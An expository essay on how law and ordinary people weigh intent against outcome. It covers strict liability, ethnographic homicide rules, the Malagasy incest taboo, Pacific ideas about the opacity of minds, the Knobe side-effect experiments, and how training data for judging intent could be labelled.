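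Penalties follow the legal labels only loosely. In a second *Director of Public Prosecutions, Gauteng v Pistorius* (2017), South African judges raised Pistorius's sentence for murder from six years to thirteen years and five months. In *Magasela v S* (2025), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa upheld another *dolus eventualis* murder conviction, of a man who had taken a cocked pistol into a neighbour's quarrel, but cut his sentence from fifteen years to eight. The minibus driver in *Humphreys*, whose offence was not murder in law, also received eight years. An English driver can receive a longer sentence than either of these two men for an offence that is not murder.

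The label matters most where the sentence is fixed. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England and, with rare exceptions, in Germany. When H. raced through Berlin in 2016, Germany had no separate offence of fatal illegal racing, and the maximum for negligent killing was five years. He could therefore face life in prison or at most a few years, depending on whether he had resigned himself to a death or trusted that it wouldn't happen. German legislators added the racing offence in 2017, with a maximum of ten years, which narrowed the gap in sentences but left the line between intention and negligence unchanged.

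## Rules and customs that disregard the wrongdoer's state of mind

A court that considers whether a killer foresaw a death may fine a speeding driver without asking whether he knew how fast he was going. Other such rules are much harsher. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, a man could be killed because one of his clansmen had killed somebody by accident. In parts of the Pacific, people may refuse to discuss what a wrongdoer was thinking, even in a legal dispute.

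A community might have a rule that disregards the wrongdoer's state of mind because its members lack the concept of intent, in which case societies don't all share the concept. But people who understand intent might adopt the same rule because they don't trust anyone to establish what a wrongdoer intended. They might also have a goal other than punishing the guilty, such as supporting a widow or preventing a feud, for which intent may matter little.

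### Strict liability in modern law

Strict liability often applies to only one element of a crime, and the prosecution must still prove the offender's state of mind about the others. English law, for example, makes it a crime for an adult to cause a child to watch a sexual act. The adult must do this intentionally, but Kupfer and colleagues point out that a reasonable mistake about the child's age is no defence if the child is under thirteen.

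Most American states have a felony murder rule. Under this rule, if a robber's gun goes off by accident and kills a shopkeeper, the robber is guilty of murder. The prosecution still has to prove that he meant to rob the shop, so the rule disregards only his attitude to the death. Defenders argue that the rule discourages dangerous crimes. Critics reply that the threat of punishment can't deter accidents, and that the punishment should fit what the robber chose to do. England abolished its version in 1957.

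In some cases of intoxication, English judges base guilt on the defendant's earlier choice to take the intoxicant. In *Lipman* (1970), a man took LSD and killed his partner while he believed he was fighting snakes. He did not intend to hurt a person, but the courts held him guilty of manslaughter because he had taken the drug voluntarily.

Strict liability is more common in civil law than in criminal law. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired apparently competent contractors and knew nothing about the shafts, but the House of Lords made him pay. American law has long held the owners of wild animals strictly liable for injuries. Dog owners traditionally had "one free bite", because until then they had no reason to think the dog dangerous, but many jurisdictions now make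 them pay for the first bite too.

Legislators can also impose strict liability in one setting and require fault in another. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a satellite must pay if the satellite falls on somebody's house, however careful the engineers were. If the satellite hits another country's satellite in orbit, the launching country pays only if it was at fault. One plausible reason is that people on the ground never agreed to the risk and can do nothing to avoid it.

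The usual argument for strict liability is that it makes whoever is best placed to prevent accidents pay for them. A factory owner who has to pay for every explosion has a reason to take care and to consider whether to make explosives at all. Strict liability also spares victims from having to prove what happened inside the factory. Neither argument implies that a careful owner is as blameworthy as someone who causes an explosion deliberately.

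Ordinary people might still find strict liability unfair when it leads to a criminal conviction. Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Wrong or Merely Prohibited*, tested this with 396 American adults in the first of three experiments. They paired four strict-liability crimes with similar crimes that require a guilty mind. For example, they paired speeding with reckless driving, and selling drugs to minors with distributing drugs. Each participant read about one crime. In some versions the offender knew the crucial fact, and in others he had innocently received false information or been deceived. One speeding driver had checked his speedometer regularly, but a mechanic had tampered with it after an argument about a bill.

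Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much punishment the offender deserved. For the ordinary crimes, an offender who knew the crucial fact got a rating about two points higher than one who had innocently received false information. For the strict-liability crimes, the gap was less than one point and not statistically significant. Nobody had told the participants which crimes were strict-liability. Ratings of moral wrongness showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of crime was too small to rule out chance.

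The other two experiments offer an explanation. Giffin and Lombrozo found that people regarded the rules behind strict-liability crimes as more arbitrary, and that breaking the rule mattered more to their judgement even when the harm was the same. Driving at 56 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 54, but it breaks a 55 limit. Lawyers have long distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them. The US Supreme Court discussed this history in *Morissette* (1952), the case of a man who took old bomb casings from an air force range, thinking nobody wanted them. The court overturned his conviction because theft, unlike many regulatory offences, requires a guilty mind.

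These results show that Americans can disregard ignorance for some offences while giving it a lot of weight for others, but not that the intuition came before the law. Most participants had probably lived for years with speed limits that the police enforce whatever the driver's excuse, even if they didn't know the term "strict liability".

### Killing, compensation and revenge

Strict liability for killing is harder to explain as a matter of convenience. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 146 societies to find out how common it has been. They collected 4,706 paragraphs, and two people independently judged whether each society had strict-liability rules. Of the 38 societies with enough information, 16 clearly had such rules, 10 were intermediate and 12 had none. The 16 included hunter-gatherers,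 herders and farmers in many parts of the world.

The excerpts behind the ratings are more varied than the totals suggest:

| Society | What happened after an accidental killing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Suku (Congo) | The killer's side owed two slaves, the same as for a deliberate killing | Present |
| Gikuyu (Kenya) | The council treated it in the same way as murder | Present |
| Northern Paiute (western United States) | The victim's relatives demanded payment, and were more likely to accept it than after a murder | Present |
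| Eastern Toraja (Indonesia) | A man cut another's leg, thinking it was an eel, and the victim bled to death; the killer paid two buffaloes | Intermediate |
| Albanians | A revolver went off while two men were examining it; the survivor counted as a murderer, but only had to pay | Intermediate |
| Igbo (Nigeria) | Some communities let the killer return from exile after 28 days and a sacrifice; others punished him like a murderer | Intermediate |

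The Northern Paiute apparently distinguished accidents from murders, since a killer was more likely to settle with money if the death was an accident. Their rating of "present" therefore doesn't mean that intent made no difference. The two raters also found these judgements difficult. They at first agreed on only 64 per cent of the societies, although they agreed on 95 per cent of those where both felt confident.

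Curtin and colleagues are cautious about totals that rest on so few societies. Three quarters of the strict-liability cases they found concerned deaths, so people may have judged lesser harms differently. Ethnographers may also be more likely to write down a rule that surprises them than one they know from home, which would make strict liability look more common than it was. The coding is good evidence that such rules existed in many unrelated places, but the 42 per cent figure could be far from the true proportion.

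Clark Barrett worked on this study, but a year later he and Rebecca Saxe objected to using its ratings to describe whole societies. They quote a scholar of Igbo justice who writes that "Igbos distinguish between murder and manslaughter" and describes how families negotiated the penalty according to the circumstances and their past relations. The Gikuyu council treated accidental killing like murder, but Barrett and Saxe point out that the Gikuyu judged one another in detail by honesty, generosity, justice, courage and temperance, so the homicide rule describes only part of their morality.

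The Igbo evidence is the more convincing of the two because it concerns killing. People who admire honesty and courage must pay attention to character, but they could still think that an accidental killer deserves the same penalty as a murderer. Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, wrote that the Gikuyu council was concerned chiefly with the loss of a life and not with the killer's motive. The council could have had this priority and still understood motive clearly.

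Some Igbo communities punished accidental killers like murderers because they believed that a man who killed by accident must already have committed some abomination against Ala, the earth deity. Since they did not consider him innocent, they could punish him severely and still hold that innocent people should go free. They therefore differed from a modern court at least partly about the facts.

Elsewhere, outcome-only rules may have helped to keep the peace. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. Both clans know who killed whom, but the killer's clan is sure it was an accident and the victim's clan is sure it was deliberate. Everyone nearby is allied with one clan or the other, so nobody can judge impartially. Curtin and colleagues suggest that the clans can avoid this argument if both expect to settle such cases by the outcome alone. The researchers accept that punishing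 accidents can itself cause resentment, but think people resent it less when they know the rule in advance.

This explanation fits a dispute between clans, but not every case in the archive. Among the Yi of southwest China, a man named Li-ch'ü Ta-i accidentally killed the son of Li-ch'ü Pieh-t'u. The two men seem to have belonged to the same clan, and their clansmen decided that Ta-i must die. He reluctantly agreed and twice tried to kill himself, but survived. After Pieh-t'u died, nobody insisted on Ta-i's death anymore. The clansmen may have been trying to satisfy the grieving father rather than punish Ta-i for wickedness.

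Of the 71 societies with enough information, 45 had a norm of collective guilt, under which the killer's relatives also had to pay or risked being killed themselves. The relatives had usually done nothing, so their intentions could hardly matter. But a rule that makes relatives pay can still take the killer's intentions into account, as the blood money rules of classical Islamic law did. Among the societies with information on both practices, fewer than half of those with collective guilt also had strict liability.

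Modern companies are in a similar position to these families. American courts may hold a business liable for an injury that none of its staff intended or could have foreseen, even where an individual would owe nothing. Barrett and Saxe describe an experiment in which American college students assigned more liability to a truck driver who hit a cyclist if the trip was for business. The sociologist Donald Black sees this as a continuation of an old pattern, with the organisation replacing the family as the source of compensation. The parallel is limited because shareholders are not legitimate targets for revenge killing, but it shows that people who care a lot about individual intent can set it aside when a group is paying.

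The Enga of Papua New Guinea consider intent in some cases but not in others. Their village courts deal with marital and property disputes and aim to restore good relations. According to Barrett and Saxe, these courts ignore intentions after accidents and first offences, and the wrongdoer's family and neighbours usually help him pay. They are less willing to help someone who keeps offending. Serious or repeat offenders go to the formal courts, where lawyers argue about evidence of intent. Neighbours can see for themselves when someone repeatedly causes trouble, but this is only a rough sign of bad intentions because some people are just careless.

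American civil courts separate the same two tasks within a single case. They can award compensatory damages to make up for the victim's loss, sometimes without finding any fault. If the defendant behaved outrageously, for example with reckless indifference to other people's safety, they can add punitive damages. Similarly, the Malagasy village assembly can make someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket on purpose pay something on top of the replacement.

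### Incest and taboo in Madagascar

Malagasy villagers seem to expect incest to bring disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related. They told Astuti and Bloch, who did long fieldwork in three regions of Madagascar, that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. Distant cousins may learn that they are related only when a disaster reveals it, and people judge how serious the incest was by how much damage followed. The community repairs the damage with rituals that are expensive and sometimes dangerous.

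But when the same people assign blame, they consider what the couple knew. The anthropologists told some of them a story about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and had sex. The listeners said the siblings were not at fault, but that terrible misfortune would still come to their children and families. They were much harsher about young couples who ignored their elders' warnings, or who threatened suicide if their families tried to separate them.

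Astuti and Bloch conclude that people think separately about who deserves blame, for which intent matters, and about what would become of a society that allowed incest. Kinship gives these villagers a lasting order in which everyone has a place, and incest threatens that order so badly that blame becomes irrelevant.

Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, doubt that the case needs such an elaborate explanation. They distinguish judging that an act broke a norm, judging that a person is to blame for it, and judging what that person owes or should suffer. The belief that incest ruins crops is only a belief about cause and effect, so it is none of these judgments. A bullet can kill a bystander whether the shooter was aiming at him or at a bottle. The Malagasy verb for committing incest, *mandoza*, literally means to cause a calamity, which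 suggests to them that people see the disaster as a natural consequence rather than a punishment. Neighbours who help with the rituals may then be like people who help one another after a hurricane.

They also argue that deliberate incest should threaten the social order more than accidental incest does, so fear for that order can't explain why intent stops mattering. The Bara of southern Madagascar believe the harm from incest affects only the couple and their children.

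These objections seem strong. If incest works like a poison, ignorance doesn't protect against it, just as insecticide makes villagers ill even if somebody believed it was safe. Sousa and Swiney point out that the published fieldwork doesn't settle whether people think deliberate incest brings a worse disaster, or whether they think a couple who knew what they were doing should pay more towards the rituals.

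Other Malagasy taboos vary in how much the wrongdoer's knowledge matters. Families inherit rules from their ancestors about what they may not eat, kill or say. If a fisherman breaks certain taboos at sea, his canoe will never catch a turtle again, whoever owns it and whatever he knew. Young children, however, suffer nothing for breaking a taboo because they cannot understand it. Astuti and Bloch also report a study in which fifteen adults heard about an abandoned baby whom strangers had raised. Eighty per cent said that eating his birth father's forbidden food would not hurt him because he didn't know about the taboo. The rest thought that he would fall ill or go mad, and that a diviner would eventually find out why.

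Some psychologists have proposed that people everywhere judge violations involving food and sex with little regard for intent, because such acts disgust them and a contaminated person is dangerous whatever he meant to do. Early experiments supported this. Kupfer and colleagues report that in later research, which some of them worked on, intent mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones once experimenters made it equally clear in both cases. A study in Iran, where purity is an important moral value, had the same result. Kupfer and colleagues compare disgust with the horror of seeing someone stabbed, which we would feel even if the stabbing was an accident, though we would blame the person much less.

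### Opacity of mind in the Pacific

A society whose members never considered other people's intentions would be better evidence of a missing concept than any single rule about killing or incest. Some accounts of the Pacific societies that regard other minds as opaque seem to come close to describing one. People there may disapprove of speculating in public about what someone else is thinking. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, if a child says that someone is sad, an adult may reply that the person is crying. Curtin and colleagues cite this as an example of adults teaching children to concentrate on what they can see. It also shows that the children had started talking about feelings without much encouragement.

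The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey proposed in 2008 that many of these societies share a "doctrine of the opacity of other minds". Duranti (2014) recounts in *Opacity of other minds* that they accepted that people everywhere can guess what others think, but argued that local ideas about proper speech may stop people from doing so openly. On this view, cultures differ in how willing people are to talk about minds and in how necessary they think such talk is.

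In *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'*, Rumsey (2013) examined the opacity doctrine among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. His transcripts of legal disputes contain almost no claims about what a particular person was thinking. Speakers argued instead that only God could know why someone had committed an offence. Ku Waru parents and young children also mentioned specific beliefs and desires much less often than North American families did.

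Barrett and Saxe, following Rumsey, think that when the Ku Waru judge an offence, they distrust what people say about their state of mind rather than simply ignoring the mind. A man who has taken his neighbour's pig has every reason to claim that he thought it was his own, and nobody can check. When others in the dispute say that only God knows his reasons, they may be warning against accepting his story. Ku Waru families also talk a lot about lying and deceit, which would be odd if they had no interest in hidden thoughts. Suspecting a lie means supposing that the speaker believes something different from what he says.

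This evidence makes it very unlikely that the Ku Waru lack the concept of intention, but it comes from one community, and distrust may not explain the doctrine everywhere. Experiments in Fiji suggest that some people who live with a similar norm think less about intentions unless prompted. Not discussing motives could plausibly lead people to think about them less.

The doctrine may also have more to do with manners and politics than with knowledge. The Korowai of West Papua often say that other minds are opaque. *Think Twice. Opacity beliefs and the grammar of inner state expressions* interprets this as expressing two concerns, that other people are dangerously unpredictable and that everyone should be free to act as they choose. Telling a man what he really wants could then insult his independence. Duranti suggests that people also avoid making claims about what others think because they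 could be held responsible for those claims.

European lawyers have also doubted that courts can know what a person intended. Thomas Brian, a fifteenth-century English chief justice, remarked that a court can't try a man's thoughts, because even the devil doesn't know them. English courts later inferred intentions from conduct, much as classical Muslim jurists inferred them from the weapon. A court that considers even this too speculative has to judge by what happened. It may then order the same compensation for an accident as for a deliberate injury, even though everyone present understands the difference and has a private opinion about which it was.

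## The everyday idea of doing something intentionally

People who can tell a deliberate injury from an accident must have some idea of what makes an act intentional, even if nobody in their village or court ever defines it. In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe, who later became a leading experimental philosopher, asked American students what it means to do something intentionally, and used short stories to test which features mattered. They found five components. The deliberate poisoner at the well has all of them:

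- *Desire*: he wants the villagers dead.
- *Belief*: he thinks that the insecticide will kill them.
- *Intention*: he has decided to pour it in.
- *Awareness*: he knows what he is doing while he pours.
- *Skill*: he is able to do it reliably, and doesn't succeed by a fluke.

Skill matters more in a game. If a beginner aims at the bullseye and hits it by luck, most people wouldn't say he hit it intentionally, even though he wanted to hit it and tried to.

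Criminal codes use only some of these components. Acting "purposely" under the Model Penal Code requires something like desire and intention, while acting "knowingly" requires only awareness that a result is practically certain. Skill is irrelevant, so a terrible shot who aims at his rival and kills him by luck is guilty of murder. Ordinary people seem to agree about such killings. In a later experiment by Knobe, most people said that a man who killed his aunt with a lucky shot had killed her intentionally, though few said the same about an equally lucky shot that won a contest. People apparently require less skill to call an act intentional when the act is bad.

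Malle and Nelson recommended that the law adopt everyday concepts wherever they conflict with legal ones, so that jurors could understand what judges ask them. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, reply that this makes sense only if ordinary people share one concept and apply it systematically.

### Words for wanting, knowing and doing

A concept could be common among American students and missing elsewhere. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have long argued that about 65 simple meanings, including WANT, KNOW, THINK and DO, have an exact equivalent in every language, and that all other meanings are built from these. INTEND isn't on their list, so they would have to paraphrase "she did it on purpose" as something like "she did it because she wanted to do it".

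Critics point to languages that divide up mental life differently. Kalam, spoken in highland Papua New Guinea, uses one verb for knowing, thinking, seeing, hearing and feeling. Defenders usually reply that such a verb has several distinct meanings, much as Spanish *querer* means both "want" and "love". Critics object that this reply could explain away almost any counterexample. Defenders answer that grammar can separate the meanings. For example, *querer* means "want" before a verb and usually "love" before a person's name.

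Speakers of Kalam may well distinguish knowing from seeing without separate verbs, as Spanish speakers distinguish wanting from loving, so the lack of a separate verb is weak evidence that they lack the concept. But even if every language had an exact equivalent of WANT, we still wouldn't know whether people count an unwanted result as intentional when the person who caused it knew it would happen.

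### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 Knobe put a version of this question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In his story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent of them said he had helped the environment intentionally.

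Philosophers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It is puzzling because the chairman's attitude looks the same in both stories. He knows what will happen to the environment and doesn't care. Since he desires neither the harm nor the help, he seems to cause neither intentionally under the five components. Most people seem to think that knowing about a side effect is enough to make it intentional when it is bad, but not when it is good.

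An English or German lawyer could agree with the majority that the harm was intentional, because both legal systems can treat a practically certain side effect as intended. To be consistent, the lawyer would also have to call the help intentional, although criminal courts don't have to decide whether someone improved the environment on purpose.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,982 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 psychological findings in 36 countries and territories. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of 5.34 when asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed the environment, and 2.17 when asked whether he had intentionally helped it. The standardised difference (Cohen's *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers) was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's experiment. About half of the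 findings in the project failed to replicate, but this one appeared clearly in 95 per cent of the individual samples and was significantly reversed in none.

However, the size of the effect varied between samples more than chance would explain. The effect was also one of only three findings whose strength depended significantly on how WEIRD the country was.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the project was a poor test of cultural differences. Thirty-nine per cent of participants were in the United States, and the project's researchers recruited the rest mainly through universities. Students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble other people in their own countries. Some participants were also migrants, including up to 61 per cent of those in the United Arab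 Emirates. The average participant, counting the Americans, was slightly closer to the United States than Germany is on a measure of cultural distance based on the World Values Survey.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated a typical psychological effect and found that the project's comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD countries would have detected even a strong cultural influence only 28 per cent of the time. When they re-analysed the real data using cultural distance, most of the original conclusions held, and the side-effect effect was again weaker in samples culturally further from the United States. Such a design is most likely to detect cultural variation in large effects like this one. If a difference is visible even among fairly similar samples, it could well be larger between populations that have less in common.

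Within one rich country, Germany, the effect is close to universal. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave one version of the story to each of 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5 per cent called it intentional, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who read about the help. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people with no migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers. The researchers compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so these differences need confirming. Some immigrants may also have found the German wording harder to follow.

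### Chiefs, executives and co-workers

Evidence from villages is much scarcer. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, tested 464 people in eleven groups, nine of which took part in the main experiment. They rewrote the story so that a leader, either a chief executive or a high chief depending on local custom, approves an agricultural policy that will increase the community's profits. He says he cares only about profit, and the policy then either harms or helps the local environment.

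| Group | People | Leader | Side effect they more often called intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, public places | 60 | Executive | Harm |
| Atlanta, students | 25 | Executive | Harm |
| Seoul, public places | 34 | Executive | Harm |
| Chiapas, Mexico, plantation employees | 16 | Executive | Harm |
| Chiapas, Guatemalan seasonal workers | 17 | Executive | Harm (weak trend) |
| San Pedro Sula, Honduras, company staff | 35 | Executive | Harm (weak trend) |
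| Talamanca, Costa Rica, Bribri villagers | 21 | Chief | Harm (weak trend) |
| Motalava, Vanuatu, villagers | 67 | Chief | Help (weak trend) |
| Savai'i, Samoa, villagers | 73 | Chief | Help |

Robbins and colleagues conclude that the side-effect effect has limited generality. Small samples may partly explain this finding. With 17 or 21 people in a group, only a very large difference reaches statistical significance, and the three groups with a weak trend towards "harm" leaned the same way as the Americans.

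The Samoan result is harder to explain away. The Samoan participants read both versions, and about half gave the same answer to each. Among those who changed their answer, 73 per cent said the chief had helped the environment intentionally but had not harmed it intentionally. So a little over a third of all the Samoan participants reversed the American pattern. In Vanuatu, the reported percentages imply that 18 people showed the reversed pattern and 10 showed the American one. Robbins and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

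They ran three more experiments to find the cause of the reversal. In the first, American students read about a high chief instead of an executive. 82 per cent called the harm intentional and 14 per cent called the help intentional, so the word "chief" alone doesn't cause the reversal.

In the second, some of the Samoan and Vanuatu villagers also read about a commoner. Around 90 per cent said the chief had helped intentionally, but 42 per cent of the Samoans and 56 per cent of the people in Vanuatu said this about the commoner. In the harm story, the leader's status didn't affect whether people called the harm intentional, though they blamed the commoner more than the chief.

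The last experiment showed that status can affect Americans' judgments too. About half of the students who read about a co-worker said the co-worker had harmed the environment intentionally, compared with 92 per cent of a similar group who read about a chief executive.

Robbins and colleagues suggest that villagers hesitate to condemn a chief because punishing wrongdoers is usually the chief's own job. The villagers may also not have believed the chief when he claimed not to care about the land. Because a chief is supposed to look after the village, they might assume that he meant to improve it. They would then disagree with Americans about the facts of the story, but could still mean the same thing by "intentionally".

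Evidence from Indians is mixed. Robbins and colleagues cite a study in which Indian participants also called helpful side effects more intentional than harmful ones, whether they answered in Hindi or English. In an earlier study, Hindi-speaking students at Princeton and Yale showed the usual effect. The results could differ because of where the students lived, or because they were a small and highly educated group.

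People may also disagree about which part of an intention matters most. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* (Plaks, Fortune and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *distal intent*, a focus on the goal, from *proximal intent*, a focus on carrying out the physical act. Students in Canada and China read about a woman who plans to poison her husband in a restaurant. In one version, her plan works. In another, she is thinking about killing him when he dies of an allergy to a different dish. In a third, she deliberately pours the poison while her mind isn't on killing him. In a fourth, neither kind of intent is prominent.

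On average, students in the two countries held Barbara most responsible when both kinds of intent were prominent and least responsible when neither was. But when the goal was more prominent, the Canadians judged her more harshly than the Chinese students did. When the physical act was more prominent, the Chinese students were, if anything, harsher. A second experiment found a similar contrast between North Americans and South Asians.

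Everyone paid attention to what was in Barbara's mind, so this looks more like a difference in weight than a missing concept. In the Canadian and Chinese comparison, Plaks and colleagues combined ratings of intentionality, responsibility, blame and general disapproval into one score, so the comparison can't show which of these judgements differed. Two more experiments found a similar contrast between men and women in the United States, with men putting more weight on the goal and women on the physical act.

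### Judges and law students

The side-effect effect also appeared among French judges, even though lawyers learn to separate what someone intended from what happened. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde chose France, where professional judges decide nearly all criminal trials, and gave both versions of the chairman story to 36 judges with almost 17 years' experience on average. Eighty-six per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, and 11 per cent said he had helped it intentionally.

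Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde think these answers conflict with criminal law's official concept of intention, which they say requires both knowledge and desire whatever the outcome. That conclusion seems premature, because French legal writers generally count a known, inevitable consequence as intended. The judges' answer about the harm could therefore be legally correct, and only their different answer about the help needs another explanation.

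A second experiment raises a more serious problem. Another 32 judges read about a mayor who approves a new road although he knows it will harm the environment. The building work temporarily disturbs the animals nearby in the mild version and kills them in the severe one. The judges rated how far they agreed that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally, and the average rating was 3.33 out of 7 for the mild version and 5.18 for the severe one. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde call this the severity effect. If severity were part of the concept of intention, whether someone broke a vase intentionally could depend on how much the vase was worth.

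The German researchers Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020) offered a less troubling explanation in *Not as Bad as Painted?*. They suggested that some readers might not consider a temporary disturbance to be harm. They gave the road story to 80 advanced law students and 80 laypeople. The law students averaged 4.20 for the mild version and 4.95 for the severe one. Five of the 41 law students who read the mild version said the mayor had not intentionally harmed the environment because it had not been harmed. Without these five, the gap was small enough to be chance. Only one layperson, however, gave this reason, and the severity effect remained among laypeople.

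Prochownik and colleagues then wrote four new stories in which even the mild outcome was clearly harmful. In one, a hospital tests a drug that destroys either a tenth of patients' hearing or all of it. Among 394 law students and laypeople, they found no significant effect of severity. They also noted that some forms of intent in German law, such as *dolus eventualis*, don't require desire.

But the new stories were a weak test. The law students rated the mild harms 5.4 out of 7 for seriousness and the severe ones 5.7, and the laypeople's ratings were nearly as close. If people hardly noticed a difference in severity, it isn't surprising that their judgements of intention hardly changed. The participants were also students, so it is still unclear whether severity sways experienced judges.

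A wrongdoer's character may be a bigger source of error than the severity of the harm. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* reports five experiments with 1,446 people in total. Participants judged that a morally bad company director caused a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than a morally good one did. Both laypeople and legal professionals did this. The severity of the harm had only limited and inconsistent effects.

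### Sorting fault into legal categories

Jurors in many American states have to decide which of the Model Penal Code's grades fits a defendant. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), by Francis Shen and colleagues, tested how well laypeople can do this. People were fairly good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but often failed to distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. A follow-up by Matthew Ginther and colleagues, *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), found that performance depended partly on the wording of the stories and definitions.

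Earlier work by Paul Robinson and John Darley was more encouraging. But Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, who review these experiments, conclude that in most studies people have considerable difficulty telling the categories apart and ranking them by blame. Jury instructions usually help little.

The trouble over knowledge and recklessness concerns people who foresee a harm without wanting it, and legal systems also disagree about them. Ordinary speech may have no sharp boundary between being practically certain of a result and seeing a serious risk of it. If so, lawyers who want one have to draw it themselves and teach it to jurors.

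### Part of the concept or a bias

Researchers disagree about whether the side-effect effect is a mistake. Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of the everyday concept of intentional action. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo think that people use norms as evidence, because a chairman who knowingly breaks a norm against harming the environment reveals more about his state of mind than one who happens to comply with it. Others, drawing on work by the psychologist Mark Alicke, think the effect is a mistake in which people first want to blame the chairman and then exaggerate how much he controlled or intended the harm.

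Kneer and Skoczeń looked for a bias in judgments of negligence by letting people compare the cases directly. Their paper, *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer decides not to protect her workers' lodgings against flooding and spends the money on their kitchens. Some people read that the river stayed low, and others that it flooded and killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent.

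The differences were much smaller when the same people judged both endings. This suggests that, on reflection, most people don't think the ending should change their view of what the farmer ought to have known. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the best remedy was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. Judgements about punishment were different, and the researchers do not regard the influence of outcomes on them as a bias.

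The side-effect effect holds up much better under direct comparison. The French judges read both versions of the chairman story, and 78 per cent still gave different answers. So did 71 per cent of the American students who read both versions of a story about a high chief, almost all of them in the usual direction. People who see both versions and still answer differently probably aren't just being careless. This favours the view that moral considerations affect what most of these people mean by "intentionally", although people can also apply a confused concept consistently. The severity effect has yet to be tested this way, because each person in the experiments on the mayor's road saw only one level of harm.

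Even where the side-effect effect is strong, a minority of people don't show it. Some of them may call a side effect intentional only if the person acting wanted it, whether it was good or bad, as the five components imply. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and the philosopher Alfred Mele have suggested that ordinary people have "two and a half" concepts of intentional action.

The two explanations call for different training data. Suppose developers train an AI system on stories people have labelled "intentional" or "not intentional". If moral judgement belongs to the concept, a system that treats the chairman's harm as intentional and his help as unintentional has learned the word correctly, and removing the asymmetry would make it misinterpret most speakers. If outcomes merely bias people's judgements, the system will learn the bias too, and might treat a high death toll as evidence that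 a driver meant to kill. Developers could reduce this bias by asking people to judge the driver's state of mind before revealing what happened, or by showing them both outcomes.

Separate labels for what the driver wanted, what he knew and whether he accepted the risk would be more useful than a single answer about intent. A system could then apply either the English test of virtual certainty or the German test of acceptance to the same facts. Separate labels would also make it easier to see why people disagree. If half the labels came from Americans and half from Samoans who reverse the side-effect effect, the average might show no asymmetry, and the system would learn a concept that neither group uses.

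## How much intent counts against outcome in different societies

How much weight people give to intent depends partly on what researchers ask them. In experiments Fiery Cushman published in 2008, people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the person who did it wanted to cause harm and believed he would. Whether he actually harmed anyone mattered little. The outcome mattered far more when Cushman asked how much blame or punishment the person deserved.

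According to Kupfer and colleagues' review of these experiments, Cushman explains the results by proposing that people have one mental process for assessing intentions and beliefs and another for identifying who caused the damage. On his account, judgements of wrongness depend on the first, while judgements of blame and punishment depend on both. Children's judgements seem to develop in the same order. By four or five, children are less inclined to call an accident naughty, but until about seven they still base punishment largely on the outcome.

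People may weigh intent differently when they judge wrongness than when they judge punishment, which complicates comparisons between societies. Someone might think that a man who poisoned a well by mistake did nothing very wrong but should still face some punishment. If one researcher asked about wrongness in one village and another asked about punishment in the next, they could report that the villages weigh intent differently even if the villagers held the same views.

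### Ten societies and four offences

Barrett and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same questions in all ten societies. Each participant heard four stories, one each about the blow, the theft, the poisoned well and the broken food taboo. In one story the man acted deliberately, and in another by accident. The other two didn't state his intentions but gave him a motive either for or against the act. For example, he might take another man's bag after seeing that it held either expensive things or nothing of value.

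Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did. The researchers therefore grouped the deliberate and motivated acts as "high intent" and the others as "low intent", so some low-intent acts were not accidents. They also combined the ratings of badness, punishment and reputation, which generally rose and fell together.

Across all the societies and offences, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. A typical participant with a 50 per cent chance of calling a low-intent act "bad" or "very bad" would have about an 83 per cent chance of saying this about the high-intent version. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for food taboos, where the effect was not quite statistically significant. Participants thought poisoning had the worst effects on its victims, so intent can still matter a lot when the harm is severe.

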